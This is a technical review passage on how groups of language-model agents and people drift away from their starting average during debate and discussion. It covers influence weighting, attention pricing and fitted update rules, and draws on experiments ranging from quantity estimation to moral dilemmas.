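Choi and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote on the agents' first answers. They used five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and judging which of two replies is better. The nine debate settings combined three lengths (two, three or five rounds) with three structures: agents read all the others, agents read only some of the others, or a central agent combined the answers.

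Averaged over the seven benchmarks, voting scored 76.9 per cent with Qwen and 72.4 with Llama. The best debate setting scored 73.8 and 69.9.

With Qwen, voting's lead in these averages comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99 per cent and the best overall debate setting scored 76. On the other six benchmarks, both average about 73 per cent. When the best of the nine debate settings is chosen separately for each benchmark, debate beats voting on five of the seven benchmarks with Qwen and on two with Llama. However, choosing the setting after seeing the results favours debate.

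Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how software extracts answers from the agents' text. On school mathematics, debate scored 75 per cent and voting 67 per cent with an older extraction method. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put their answers in a fixed format, debate scored 89 per cent and voting 94 per cent.

The martingale theorem concerns the mean accuracy of the individual agents, before any vote. With Qwen, mean accuracy barely changed over five rounds in medicine (80.2 per cent throughout) or sentence completion (79.0 to 78.7), but it fell from 77.4 to 72.9 per cent in school mathematics and from 49.4 to 40.5 in formal logic. The logic benchmark has 126 questions, so chance changes on individual questions should mostly cancel, and a steady fall of nine points looks like real downward drift.

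Choi and colleagues also ran a more direct test on formal logic, with agents that each read only some of the other agents. They repeated the next round five times and compared its mean accuracy with the previous round's accuracy. The two accuracies differed by at most 2.3 points in six comparisons, which fits the theorem better.

### Adding drift on purpose

A group that answers questions has good reason to move away from its starting average if that average is wrong. Choi and colleagues tried to achieve this by freezing an agent's answer once it was correct. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic after the final vote was 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for ordinary debate. This method requires knowing the correct answer in advance. They also tested two versions that use the majority's answer in place of the correct one, but these averaged at most 76.3 per cent over the seven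 benchmarks, just below the simple vote.

Two papers from 2026 change how the agents update instead. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent states its confidence along with its answer. Listeners add that confidence to their counts, rather than adding one for every answer. Suppose all agents have a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer, and state a confidence of 0.9 when they are right and 0.6 when they are wrong. Correct answers then receive 0.54 of every 0.78 units of confidence, or 69 per cent, so the expected belief rises from 0.6 toward 0.69.

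The theorem assumes that the agents are identical, all read each other, and weight answers by confidence, and that correct answers carry more confidence on average. The proof also replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages. That step is exact if the total confidence in a round is fixed, but not in general. If confidence in correct answers is higher on average but varies widely, and the agents' counts are small, the expected belief can fall.

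Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach them to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence of others. The trained agents beat a vote among untrained ones in 15 of 16 comparisons, by up to 6 points. Training alone could explain some of this gain, so a fairer comparison is with agents trained to combine answers without a reward for accurate confidence. When both kinds of agent started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the confidence-trained agents did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, though often by less than a point.

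In a separate intervention, Zhu and colleagues varied the starting answers by sampling ten and keeping five with as many different conclusions as possible. With Qwen, this raised the chance of at least one correct starting answer from 79 to 91 per cent. Selecting answers this way changes the average from which drift is measured, but not how agents update.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a private critique to the model. After reading the others' answers, an agent judges them for itself and adds a fixed number of extra counts, m, divided among the possible answers. If the agents it reads have the same mean belief as it does, its expected belief changes by

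(expected extra counts for the correct answer − m·pᵢ) / (new total count).

A critique raises the expected belief only if the share of its counts that goes to the correct answer is larger than the agent's current belief in that answer. If each critique adds 2 counts for the five agents with a belief of 0.6 and a total count of 5, and 1.5 of those 2 go to the correct answer on average, the new total is 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 and the expected belief rises by (1.5 − 1.2)/12, or 2.5 percentage points. If only 1 of the 2 counts went to the correct answer, the expected belief would fall.

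The critique has the form of a prior pull toward 0.75, but the pull weakens as the counts accumulate. If the numerator stayed at 0.3, the next two rounds would add 1.6 and 1.2 points, and the total gain would grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

To strengthen the critique, Liu, Chen and colleagues sample several of a model's solutions to a problem, show the model two of them and reward it for a correct final answer. They report that this training improves debate on mathematics problems. But it also rewards correct first answers, so higher accuracy after a debate could come from better first answers as well as from more upward drift.

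### Exposure and realized influence

Every agent in these debate models uses all the answers it sees. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, separate what an agent could read, its exposure, from what actually affects it, which they call realized influence. They score each source by multiplying the reader's exposure to it by the source's social power, which is higher when powerful agents read that source. If sᵢⱼ is the score that reader i gives source j, the realized weight is

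wᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^(1/β) / Σₖ sᵢₖ^(1/β).

The number β is the attention width. The table shows a reader with three sources whose scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Attention width β | Weight on first source | Weight on second source | Weight on third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 33.2% | 31.9% |

An agent with narrow attention gives nearly all the weight to its highest-scoring source, while one with wide attention weights everyone it reads almost equally.

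In the experiments, attention width is a setting in the software that runs the discussion. The software ranks a reader's sources by weight, shows messages from the top sources until those sources cover 90 per cent of the total weight, and hides the rest. With a width of 0.1, the reader in the table would see only the first source. The experiments can therefore show what happens when agents read selectively, but not how selectively a language model reads when given every message.

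### How many agents the average really contains

Liu, Zhang and colleagues measure the concentration of influence by the effective sample size. If agent i's starting value has a share qᵢ in the final average, this is

N_eff = 1 / (q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²).

The effective sample size, N_eff, equals the number of agents, n, when all the shares are equal, and 1 when a single agent has the entire share. If the starting values are equally accurate and have independent errors, the final average is as accurate as a plain average of N_eff of them. French's line of three agents, with shares of 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, has an N_eff of 49/17, or about 2.88.

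The same number limits drift. Substituting it into the earlier covariance formula gives

|drift| ≤ (standard deviation of starting values) × √(n/N_eff − 1).

If half of twelve agents start at 80 and half at 20, the standard deviation is 30. With an effective sample size of 9.8, unequal influence can't move the average by more than about 14 points. With an effective sample size of 3, the formula's limit is 52 points, which restricts nothing because the average can move at most 30 points within the range of the starting values.

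Under narrow attention, a few agents can dominate a population of any size. Suppose one agent is the top source for all the others and has a top source of its own. As attention narrows, each of these two agents ends up with half of the influence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the effective sample size is at most 8 once attention is narrow enough, and approaches 2.

Wide attention doesn't necessarily make influence equal. If links are mutual, it leads to the equal splitting described earlier, in which an agent's influence is proportional to dᵢ, the number of agents it reads. The effective sample size then approaches

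(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)² / (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²),

which equals n only if every agent reads the same number. Liu, Zhang and colleagues summarise this by writing that wide attention weights all agents equally only on undirected regular networks. Their proof establishes the "only" among undirected networks. Directed networks can also give equal weights, as the earlier one-way ring does.

In twelve-agent networks built by linking newcomers mainly to well-connected members, the calculated effective sample size was 3.0 with narrow attention and 9.8 with wide attention. In a regular network of the same size, it was 12 in both cases.

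Equal shares are not enough if the agents make the same mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues calculate the effective number of independent agents as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty agents count as only about four independent ones.

### A price for attention

To equalise influence, Liu, Zhang and colleagues give each source a price, which starts at one. Each round has two steps:

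1. Readers divide the weight they would give each source by its price, then rescale their weights to sum to one.
2. Each source multiplies its price by the total weight it has just received.

A total weight of 1.5 raises a source's penalty by 50 per cent, and readers shift toward sources with lower penalties. The penalties stop changing when every source receives a total weight of one, which makes the weights doubly stochastic.

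In French's line, a single price update removes almost all of the first-round drift. With equal weights, A, B and C receive total weights of 4/3, 5/6 and 5/6. After the update, these totals are about 1.007, 0.996 and 0.996. From starting values of 90, 50 and 10, the first round then moves the average from 50 to 50.15 instead of 56.67.

The procedure is a decentralised version of Sinkhorn's algorithm, which alternately rescales the columns and rows of a matrix. If the scores stay fixed, it converges whenever all links are mutual and every agent gives itself some weight. It fails on networks that have no suitable weights, such as the network of P, Q and R without self-weights.

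In a real discussion the scores change, and one price update per round may not fully adjust for the changes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore bound the remaining inequality in terms of how far the column sums are from one, assuming that all agents are equally stubborn. To calculate the accuracy of the final average, they also assume that who reads whom doesn't depend on the errors in the starting values.

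### Tests with language-model agents

In the main tests, most of them with Qwen2.5-7B, the groups had to pool information. In HiddenBench, each agent holds a different clue, and the group needs several of them to find the right answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues made the central agent always give the same wrong answer and never read the others. In Werewolf, villagers have to identify a hidden culprit, who sits at the centre and accuses someone else. The table gives the share of tasks on which the group was right. "Narrow" is a width of 0.1 and "wide" a width of 10.

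| Test | Narrow, no prices | Narrow, with prices | Wide, no prices | Wide, with prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, 8 agents | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Werewolf, 6 agents | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Prices greatly improve accuracy when attention is narrow but reduce it when attention is already wide. The benefit under narrow attention is smaller in larger Werewolf games. With sixteen players, fully adjusted prices raised accuracy from zero to only 0.24, and updating prices once per round raised it to 0.18. In HiddenBench, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy also collapsed under narrow attention, to 0.02, and adding prices raised it to 0.38.

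These tests measure accuracy, and a group that pools its clues successfully will often have to move away from its starting average. The tests also show that the agents were not just averaging. Under DeGroot averaging, an agent that never moves would eventually bring everyone to its answer, even with wide attention, but in these tests the other agents often rejected the central agent's answer once they had read enough clues.

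Attention width had little effect when agents had less information to pool or when no source dominated. In a debate where every agent already had the full question, accuracy was 0.30 with narrow attention and 0.37 with wide attention.

A separate experiment is closer to the question of drift, because its agents estimate a number. Twelve agents receive noisy readings of an unknown value, and the leader at the centre of the group has a wrong value. With Qwen2.5-3B, the group's error was about 42 points with narrow attention and 5 with wide attention. Prices reduced the narrow-attention error to about 16, but the results varied widely between runs. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues removed social power from the scores, the narrow-attention error was only 5.5, so the collapse depends on how the software ranks sources.

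### How far real agents depart from the model

The mathematics describes Friedkin–Johnsen agents, while the tests use language models. To connect the two, Liu, Zhang and colleagues use the Friedkin–Johnsen model to predict each new stated value from what the agents actually stated in the previous round, then measure the error. If the largest error is e and the smallest stubbornness is g, no agent's stated value can be further than e/g from the model's path. With errors of up to 5 points and a smallest stubbornness of 0.2, the limit is 25 points. With no stubbornness there is no fixed limit, because errors can add up from round to round.

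Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that the bound held in all 254 cases they checked. But they took both the largest error and the stubbornness from the same runs, and with those values the bound has to hold. The bound is useful only if it is tight, and it was often loose. In 30 per cent of cases it was 250 points or more, whereas the group errors in these experiments were below 60.

Their comparison of predicted and actual group estimates is better evidence. A weighted average of the starting values, with weights calculated from the model, explained 74 per cent of the variation in the final estimates, while the unweighted average explained 28 per cent. Unequal influence therefore accounts for much of the difference between the groups' starting and final estimates in these experiments.

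Equalising influence removes only one cause of drift, as the case of a prior pull showed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues calculate the effect of every agent adding the same small amount to its value in each round. Even if every column sums to one, adding half a point per round leaves the average 2.5 points above the model's prediction when every agent has a stubbornness of 0.2, and the gap keeps growing when no agent is stubborn.

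## Experiments that compare the starting average with the final consensus

The most direct way to look for drift is to record a group's average before and after its members communicate. Researchers did this first with people and later with language models, and the human results are a benchmark for how far an average moves when people exchange numbers.

### People estimating quantities

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, placed online participants in networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a crowd wearing hats. Everyone first answered alone. Then, in each of two rounds, they saw the mean answer of their network neighbours and could revise their own. Participants earned more money for more accurate answers.

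In the decentralized networks, everyone had four neighbours. The centralized networks were stars with one randomly chosen person at the centre. That person saw the mean of the other 39 people's answers, and the other 39 saw only that person's answer. There were 13 networks of each kind, and eight control groups of 40 people who could revise their answers twice but never saw anyone else's.

The table shows how far the group's average was from the truth, in standard deviations of the first answers. It splits the star-network tasks by whether the central person's first answer pulled the average toward the truth or away from it.

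| Group | Error of the average before | Error of the average after |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, centre pulling toward the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, centre pulling away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The average must move at least as far as its error changes, and it moves farther if it crosses the true value, so a change in error gives only a minimum for drift. In the decentralized networks, that minimum was 0.08 standard deviations on a typical task. This is small compared with the fall in the answers' standard deviation, from 0.96 to 0.55. In the control groups, none of the 34 tasks showed a statistically significant shift, so revising alone doesn't explain the movement.

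In the star networks, the average moved toward the central person's first answer. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), a dissertation that includes the same experiment, reports a correlation of 0.92 across 57 tasks between how far the central person's first answer lay above or below the group's average and how far the average later moved.

DeGroot averaging gives a rough estimate of how far the group's average should move. Most people's revised answers fell between their own previous answer and their neighbours' mean. On average, these people kept a weight of 0.63 on their own answer in the first revision and 0.74 in the second. If everyone in a star network used these weights, the group's average would move about 43 per cent of the way to the central person's first answer, even though that person is only one of 40. The experimenters chose the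 central person at random, so this pull had no consistent direction, and across all the star networks accuracy neither rose nor fell reliably.

### Accurate people revise less

The results for the decentralized networks are harder to explain. All links were mutual and everyone had four neighbours, so if everyone had given their own answer the same weight, the weights would have been doubly stochastic and the average would not have changed.

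Becker's explanation is that people whose first answers were more accurate had higher self-weights, and so changed their answers less. Accurate people also tend to start closer to their neighbours, which gives them less reason to move, but the pattern remained after Becker controlled for that distance (a partial correlation of 0.25 between initial error and revision size).

Accurate people have more influence because their self-weights are higher. If the true value is 100, and a person at 100 has a self-weight of 0.8 while a person at 40 has one of 0.6, they agree on 80, so the average moves from 70 to 80, closer to the truth. In the decentralized networks, the error of the average decreased most in tasks where accurate people revised their estimates least, with a correlation of −0.71 across 59 tasks. In the star networks, the same correlation was only −0.16, which was not statistically distinguishable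 from zero.

This evidence is correlational because nobody assigned the participants their self-weights. People also don't always average. In about 9 per cent of revisions they moved away from their neighbours' mean, and in another 8 to 10 per cent they moved past it.

### Does equal influence make groups more accurate?

An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, with groups of twelve, found that exchanging estimates reduced diversity without making the average more accurate. Becker argues from simulations that the experiment was too small to detect the improvement. Later studies have mostly reanalysed existing data, and their results make the overall conclusion less simple.

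Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, use a version of the covariance formula for drift to examine when the average moves toward the truth. Accurate people help when they are influential, but they are often already close to the average and so can hardly move it. The group becomes more accurate when influence is more closely related to accuracy than to closeness to the average, provided the average doesn't overshoot the truth.

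Pilgrim and Becker couldn't test this part of the theory, because their six datasets, which include the 2017 experiment, don't show how much influence each person had. They did find that answers moved closer together in 90 per cent of 2,236 group estimates, and that in decentralized groups, people who revised usually became more accurate even when the group's average got worse. This is possible because the mean squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their average plus the variance of their answers. If two people at 80 and 20 agree on 55 when the truth is 50, their average has moved 5 points away from the truth, but each person is now off by 5 points instead of 30.

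A stronger challenge is that the best influence structure can depend on the shape of the starting estimates. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that no influence structure is best in every case. Decentralized groups had lower errors when a normal distribution best described the starting estimates, while centralized groups did better when the estimates had a long upper tail.

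For example, suppose nine people guess 100, which is correct, and one guesses 1,100, so the average is 200. One person, chosen at random, then gets a third of the influence, and the rest is divided equally among all ten. The average falls to about 167 if that person guessed 100, which happens nine times out of ten, and rises to 500 otherwise. The expected average is still 200. Concentrated influence therefore preserves the average in expectation and usually makes it more accurate, but occasionally causes a large error.

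Almaatouq and colleagues assume that any discussion makes influence more unequal than it is in a plain average of the first answers, even when everyone has the same number of neighbours. They did not measure this, but the assumption is reasonable for people, who differ in stubbornness and persuasiveness.

### Language models that move toward the accepted answer

An early experiment with language models produced much larger movements. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten GPT-3.5 agents personas with different occupations, politics and initial beliefs. At each of 100 steps, one randomly chosen agent wrote a tweet about a claim, and another read it and reported its own opinion. A separate model converted the report into a whole number from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

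The experiment covered 15 topics with known answers, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. Each topic appeared once as a true claim and once as a false one. In most runs, two agents started at each of the five opinions, so the starting average was zero. The last two rows of the table cover only the global warming topic.

| Starting opinions | Claim | Starting average | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
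| Evenly spread | False | 0 | −1.33 |
| Evenly spread | True | 0 | 0.52 |
| All strongly agree | False | 2 | −1.3 |
| All strongly disagree | True | −2 | −1.2 |

Only the reader's opinion changes at each step, as in one-sided gossip, so the average should drift somewhat at random. Random drift can't account for the result on false claims, though. Even if every reader simply copied the writer, which maximizes the random drift, the mean over 15 topics would have a standard deviation of about 0.37, and the observed mean of −1.33 is more than three times that size. The result on true claims is much less certain, because its mean of 0.52 is less than two standard errors from zero.

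The unanimous starts are the clearest evidence against averaging. If all agents start at the same value, averaging leaves that value unchanged, whatever the weights, yet the group that started at 2 moved across most of the scale. The agents' personas, including their initial beliefs, stayed in memory throughout. The group that started at −2 on the true claim moved toward agreeing with it but never did agree.

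The two framings also help separate a pull toward the truth from a general tendency to disagree. If these two effects add up, final averages of −1.33 and 0.52 correspond to shifts of about 0.93 toward the truth and about 0.41 toward disagreement. Chuang and colleagues checked the scoring model against human ratings and found no systematic bias that would explain the lean toward disagreement. They speculate that developers train models more heavily to refute falsehoods than to endorse truths.

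Chuang and colleagues also questioned agents with the same personas ten times each without letting them interact, and the answers showed a similar tendency to move toward the truth, a comparison that a later re-test of their design takes up. Telling the agents to dismiss any information that contradicted their beliefs left the final average for false claims at −0.90, which also suggests that persuasion caused only part of the movement. The same instruction nearly eliminated the movement on true claims and left the agents much further apart. Follow-up runs with GPT-4, with the open model Vicuna and with 20 agents showed consistent trends.

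Pokharel and Dantu report, however, that opinions stay within the range of their starting values in some model families, those where an agent's hidden anchor matches its starting opinion.

### Twenty agents and a forecast that failed

Because Chuang and colleagues used questions with known answers, a model's knowledge could explain the pull. Yazici and colleagues used disputed topics: bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism, vaping, gene editing, ghosting, remote work and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. They also compared each network's outcome with its DeGroot forecast, so theirs is the most direct test of the averaging model among the studies discussed so far. Their dataset contains 764 experiments and more than 1.2 million messages.

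In the main runs, 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents exchanged short texts for 80 rounds. Most of the networks were random, with each possible one-way link present with a fixed probability, usually between 0.15 and 0.35. A few were rings or fully connected. An opening prompt made each agent love the topic, hate it or feel neutral. Another prompt, repeated every round, made the agent either "self-confident", with a weight of 0.80 on its own previous opinion, or "open-minded", with a weight of 0.60. The remaining weight was split equally among its neighbours. GPT-5 nano scored the messages, and Yazici and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

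The agents converged. In the bitcoin runs, the standard deviation of their scores fell exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Across 315 runs on all topics, the final standard deviation averaged 0.083.

The speed of convergence also matched the theory. If λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value, disagreement should halve in about

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds, which is 6.6 rounds for an eigenvalue of 0.9. Yazici and colleagues varied the self-confident agents' weight on themselves between 0.65 and 0.90 to obtain a wider range of eigenvalues, and the measured halving times followed this curve closely.

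The DeGroot forecast is the average of the starting opinions weighted by the influence vector. The agents' final opinions differed from it by an average of 0.32 on the 0-to-1 scale. When Yazici and colleagues sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the forecast predicted the correct category 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. With only for and against, it was correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

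The error of 0.32 is more informative than the three-way comparison. The agents' starting stances were equally likely to be for, neutral or against, so a weighted average of 20 of them is usually near the middle. If the three categories divide the scale equally, most forecasts are "neutral", and the comparison's score mainly reflects how often groups ended there. The error of 0.32 means that groups often finished far from the middle.

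### What a miss of 0.32 rules out

There was no reason to expect these groups to keep their plain average, because their weights were not doubly stochastic. Random one-way links give agents different numbers of listeners. Even in a fully connected network, a self-confident agent has twice the influence of an open-minded one. The experiment therefore tests the influence-weighted forecast more directly than it tests whether a group with equal influence would keep its average.

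It is still evidence about the plain average, because the two predictions are usually close. In a fully connected network with ten agents of each kind, the effective sample size is 18, and random starting stances put the forecast only about 0.03 from the plain average. The gap is larger in the sparser networks, but a typical gap of 0.32 would require an effective sample size below two, with one or two agents controlling nearly everything. The plain average therefore almost certainly moved as well.

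A wrong forecast could also mean that the agents used different weights from those in the prompt. Telling a model to give its own opinion "weight 0.80" doesn't make it calculate a weighted average of several texts. But the instructions did have some effect. When Yazici and colleagues removed the numbers but kept the personalities, the final standard deviation doubled to 0.165. The halving times also fit the eigenvalues calculated from the prompted weights. The agents therefore seem to have weighted each other's opinions roughly as instructed, even though their final consensus differed from the forecast.

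The runs with lopsided starts give the best evidence for why the average drifts. In 150 experiments on bitcoin and veganism, Yazici and colleagues gave most agents the same stance. Groups that began mostly against bitcoin stayed against it, but groups that began mostly in favour could turn against it. On veganism, the bias was toward approval. A pull toward the agents' prior views on each topic fits these results much better than unequal weights do. Unequal weights can let a minority prevail if its members happen to be influential, but with random networks there is no reason for this to favour opponents of bitcoin and supporters of veganism.

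A weak pull towards a value the model favours can also explain why the agents converged at the predicted speed but not on their starting average. Suppose this value gets 2 per cent of the weight in every update. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, the time disagreement takes to halve falls only from 6.6 rounds to 5.5, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. But after 80 rounds the pull has removed about 80 per cent of the starting average's effect. The design also made it easy for the agents to lose track of their opening stances, because the prompt they saw every round didn't repeat them. Each stance survived only through the agent's own last message and its neighbours' messages.

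The scores are a weak point because Yazici and colleagues report no comparison between GPT-5 nano's scores and human ratings. A scoring bias that varied by topic could produce the opposite biases on bitcoin and veganism, though a tendency to rate everything too low could not. They mention biases in models other than Gemini, and the dataset includes lopsided runs with GPT-5 nano as the speaker, but the published analysis concerns Gemini.

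### Moral judgements made alone and in groups

Groups of language models shift even on moral questions, which usually have no accepted answer to move toward. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable a decision was, typically one that harmed one person to benefit others. Each model first rated the dilemmas alone. Then two or three copies of it discussed the same dilemmas for six rounds, trying to reach a consensus, and each copy gave a final rating in private.

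The copies are identical, so they all have the same expected rating when they answer alone. Unequal influence and random error therefore cannot change the expected average, and a consistent difference between solo and group ratings needs another explanation.

Keshmirian and colleagues found a shift in personal dilemmas, where someone must harm another person directly. Discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. If half of a model's solo ratings on a dilemma were 4 or higher, about 64 per cent of its group ratings would be. Pairs and triads did not differ significantly. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as those about flipping a switch.

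The shift was largest for Gemma 3, whose odds rose about fivefold. It was smallest for GPT-4.1, at a factor of about 1.8, and was statistically significant there only in groups of three.

In one published example of such a shift, two agents discuss a dilemma in which a parent in wartime must hand over one of two children or lose both. The first agent rates the choice 2 and the second rates it 3. The first then moves to 4, past its partner, the second moves to 5, and both finish at 5. Averaging would have kept them between 2 and 3, but their ratings rose as each new message added another reason for leniency. This single example was chosen to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often agents overshoot.

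The shift toward utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one with the best overall consequences, was uneven. On a questionnaire that measures two parts of this view separately, five of the six models became more willing to accept harm as a means to a good end. The results for the other part, impartial concern for everyone's welfare, are hard to interpret. Keshmirian and colleagues report an overall increase, but their estimates for individual models are mostly negative, and strongly so for Llama 3.3.

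Like groups of language models, human groups accept more harm for the greater good than individuals do, according to earlier studies that Keshmirian and colleagues review. The causes may differ, since one of those studies attributes the human shift to greater sensitivity to consequences, while the models showed several different patterns.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debated everyday dilemmas, and those that agreed on a verdict appealed to more of the same values, about three out of five. This overlap measures how similar their reasoning was, but doesn't show whether the average verdict moved.

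The main weakness of the comparison between solo and group ratings is that it has no control like Becker and colleagues', in which people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The solo models answered once, while the group members argued in writing for several rounds and were told to reach a consensus. A model asked to reconsider its own rating six times alone might also become more permissive.

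## Update rules fitted to the discussions of language models

Most experiments so far compare a group's average at the start with its average at the end. The rounds in between show how each agent reacted to particular messages, and several research groups have used them to find which update rule best describes the agents' behavior.

The usual method starts by recording every agent's value in every round. For each of several candidate rules, researchers then find the weights that best predict each round from the one before, typically by least squares (minimizing the sum of squared errors). Finally, they use these fixed weights to predict discussions left out of the fitting.

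It takes several rounds to tell DeGroot averaging from averaging with a pull toward a fixed value. Suppose A starts at 80 and B at 20, and in each round both move a fifth of the way toward each other and a tenth of the way toward 80. After one round they are at 68 and 38. DeGroot averaging fits this exactly if A gives B a weight of 0.2 and B gives A a weight of 0.3. But after the second round the agents are at 63.2 and 48.2, while the same DeGroot weights predict 62 and 47. The errors are easier to see once the agents nearly agree, because DeGroot averaging then predicts almost no movement, while the pull toward 80 keeps raising both values.

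The update rules are tested on unseen discussions because extra terms can only improve a rule's fit to the data used to fit it, even when those terms correspond to nothing real.

### A pull toward one shared opinion

Probine and colleagues had groups of 30 agents post about climate change, vaccines or gun control on random networks. They used three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Before each post, an agent read a reminder of its assigned stance, up to ten posts by its neighbours and its own recent reasoning. For each of the nine combinations of model and topic, they fitted the update rules to 24 runs of about ten time steps and tested them on eight other runs.

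The eight candidate rules combine four ingredients: averaging with neighbours, attachment to the starting value, homophily (extra weight on like-minded neighbours), and a pull toward a single opinion that all the agents share. Two of the rules leave out neighbours. The table gives the error in the predicted group average, added up over a test run, with opinions on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Model and topic | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen with pull | Pull and starting value, no neighbours | Cut in error from DeGroot to Friedkin–Johnsen with pull |
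|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, climate | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 14% |
| Gemma 3, gun control | 1.37 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 24% |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1, climate | 1.53 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 2.87 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 1.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 88% |
| Qwen3, climate | 1.27 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 56% |
| Qwen3, gun control | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 66% |
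| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 60% |

The pull accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding attachment to the starting value changed the error of DeGroot averaging by less than 1 per cent. Adding homophily cut the error by up to 15 per cent when the rule had no pull, but changed it by no more than 2 per cent when the rule had one. With 60 Llama agents discussing vaccines, the pull again cut the error by 88 per cent.

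In the rule without neighbours, every agent drifts toward the shared opinion on its own. As that column shows, this rule predicts the group average about as well as one in which agents also respond to their neighbours. This makes it harder to describe these groups as averaging at all, although Probine and colleagues point out that the best-fitting weights on neighbours are still above zero.

The pull also did not improve predictions of how far apart the agents were; the error in the predicted variance rose in all nine cases, by 5 to 21 per cent. One possible reason is that a single shared target makes the rule predict more agreement than the agents reached.

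Probine and colleagues also tested whether unequal influence could explain part of the drift. For two of the nine combinations, they kept the network fixed and fitted a separate weight to every link, in a rule that already included the pull. On unseen runs, the error in the average fell slightly for Gemma on vaccines, from 0.207 to 0.192, but rose for Llama on climate, from 0.249 to 0.310. The extra weights improved the fit to the training runs in both cases, as one would expect if they mostly fit noise.

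### How much of the starting average survives

The next table gives the weights for the rule with all four ingredients. The last column, calculated from the weights, is the share of the settled values that comes from the starting values.

| Model and topic | Own current value | Neighbours | Starting value | Pull | Pull target | Share from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, climate | 0.606 | 0.081 | 0.005 | 0.308 | 0.35 | 1.6% |
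| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.662 | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.172 | 0.40 | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.599 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.371 | 0.57 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1, climate | 0.653 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.309 | 0.68 | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.669 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.289 | 0.85 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 0.667 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.261 | 0.60 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3, climate | 0.697 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.200 | 0.54 | 2.0% |
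| Qwen3, gun control | 0.680 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.64 | 0% |
| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.607 | 0.172 | 0.002 | 0.220 | 0.49 | 0.7% |

The large weights on an agent's own current value mainly slow the drift, and they partly reflect how Probine and colleagues divide time into steps. An agent that doesn't post during a step keeps its previous score, and the fit counts this as weight on the agent's own value.

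In the rule fitted to Gemma's discussions of climate, the weight on the starting value is 0.0051 and the weight on the pull is 0.3075, with a target of 0.3452, or about 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. Under doubly stochastic weights, as shown earlier, the settled average mixes the starting average and the target in the ratio of these two weights. The starting average therefore contributes 0.0051/0.3126, or 1.6 per cent. A group whose average starts at 25 settles at 66.6, and one that starts at 75 settles at 67.4. After ten steps, the gap between the two averages has shrunk from 50 points to about 2.

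Random networks don't generally have doubly stochastic weights, but this has little effect on the final average here. Each agent's settled value is a mixture of other agents' settled values, its own starting value and the target. The starting value and the target enter every agent's mixture in the same ratio, so the ratio stays the same when each settled value is repeatedly replaced by its own mixture. Unequal influence can therefore change whose starting values make up the 1.6 per cent, but not the total. Even in the most extreme case, the final average lies between 66.2 and 67.8.

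This calculation assumes that the fitted rule's weights stay constant. The rule has the weakest support for Gemma on climate, where DeGroot averaging predicted the average almost as well and the full distribution of opinions slightly better. Gemma on vaccines is a sounder example, because the rule cut the error by 85 per cent. In that case, the calculation leaves 3.8 per cent of the starting value.

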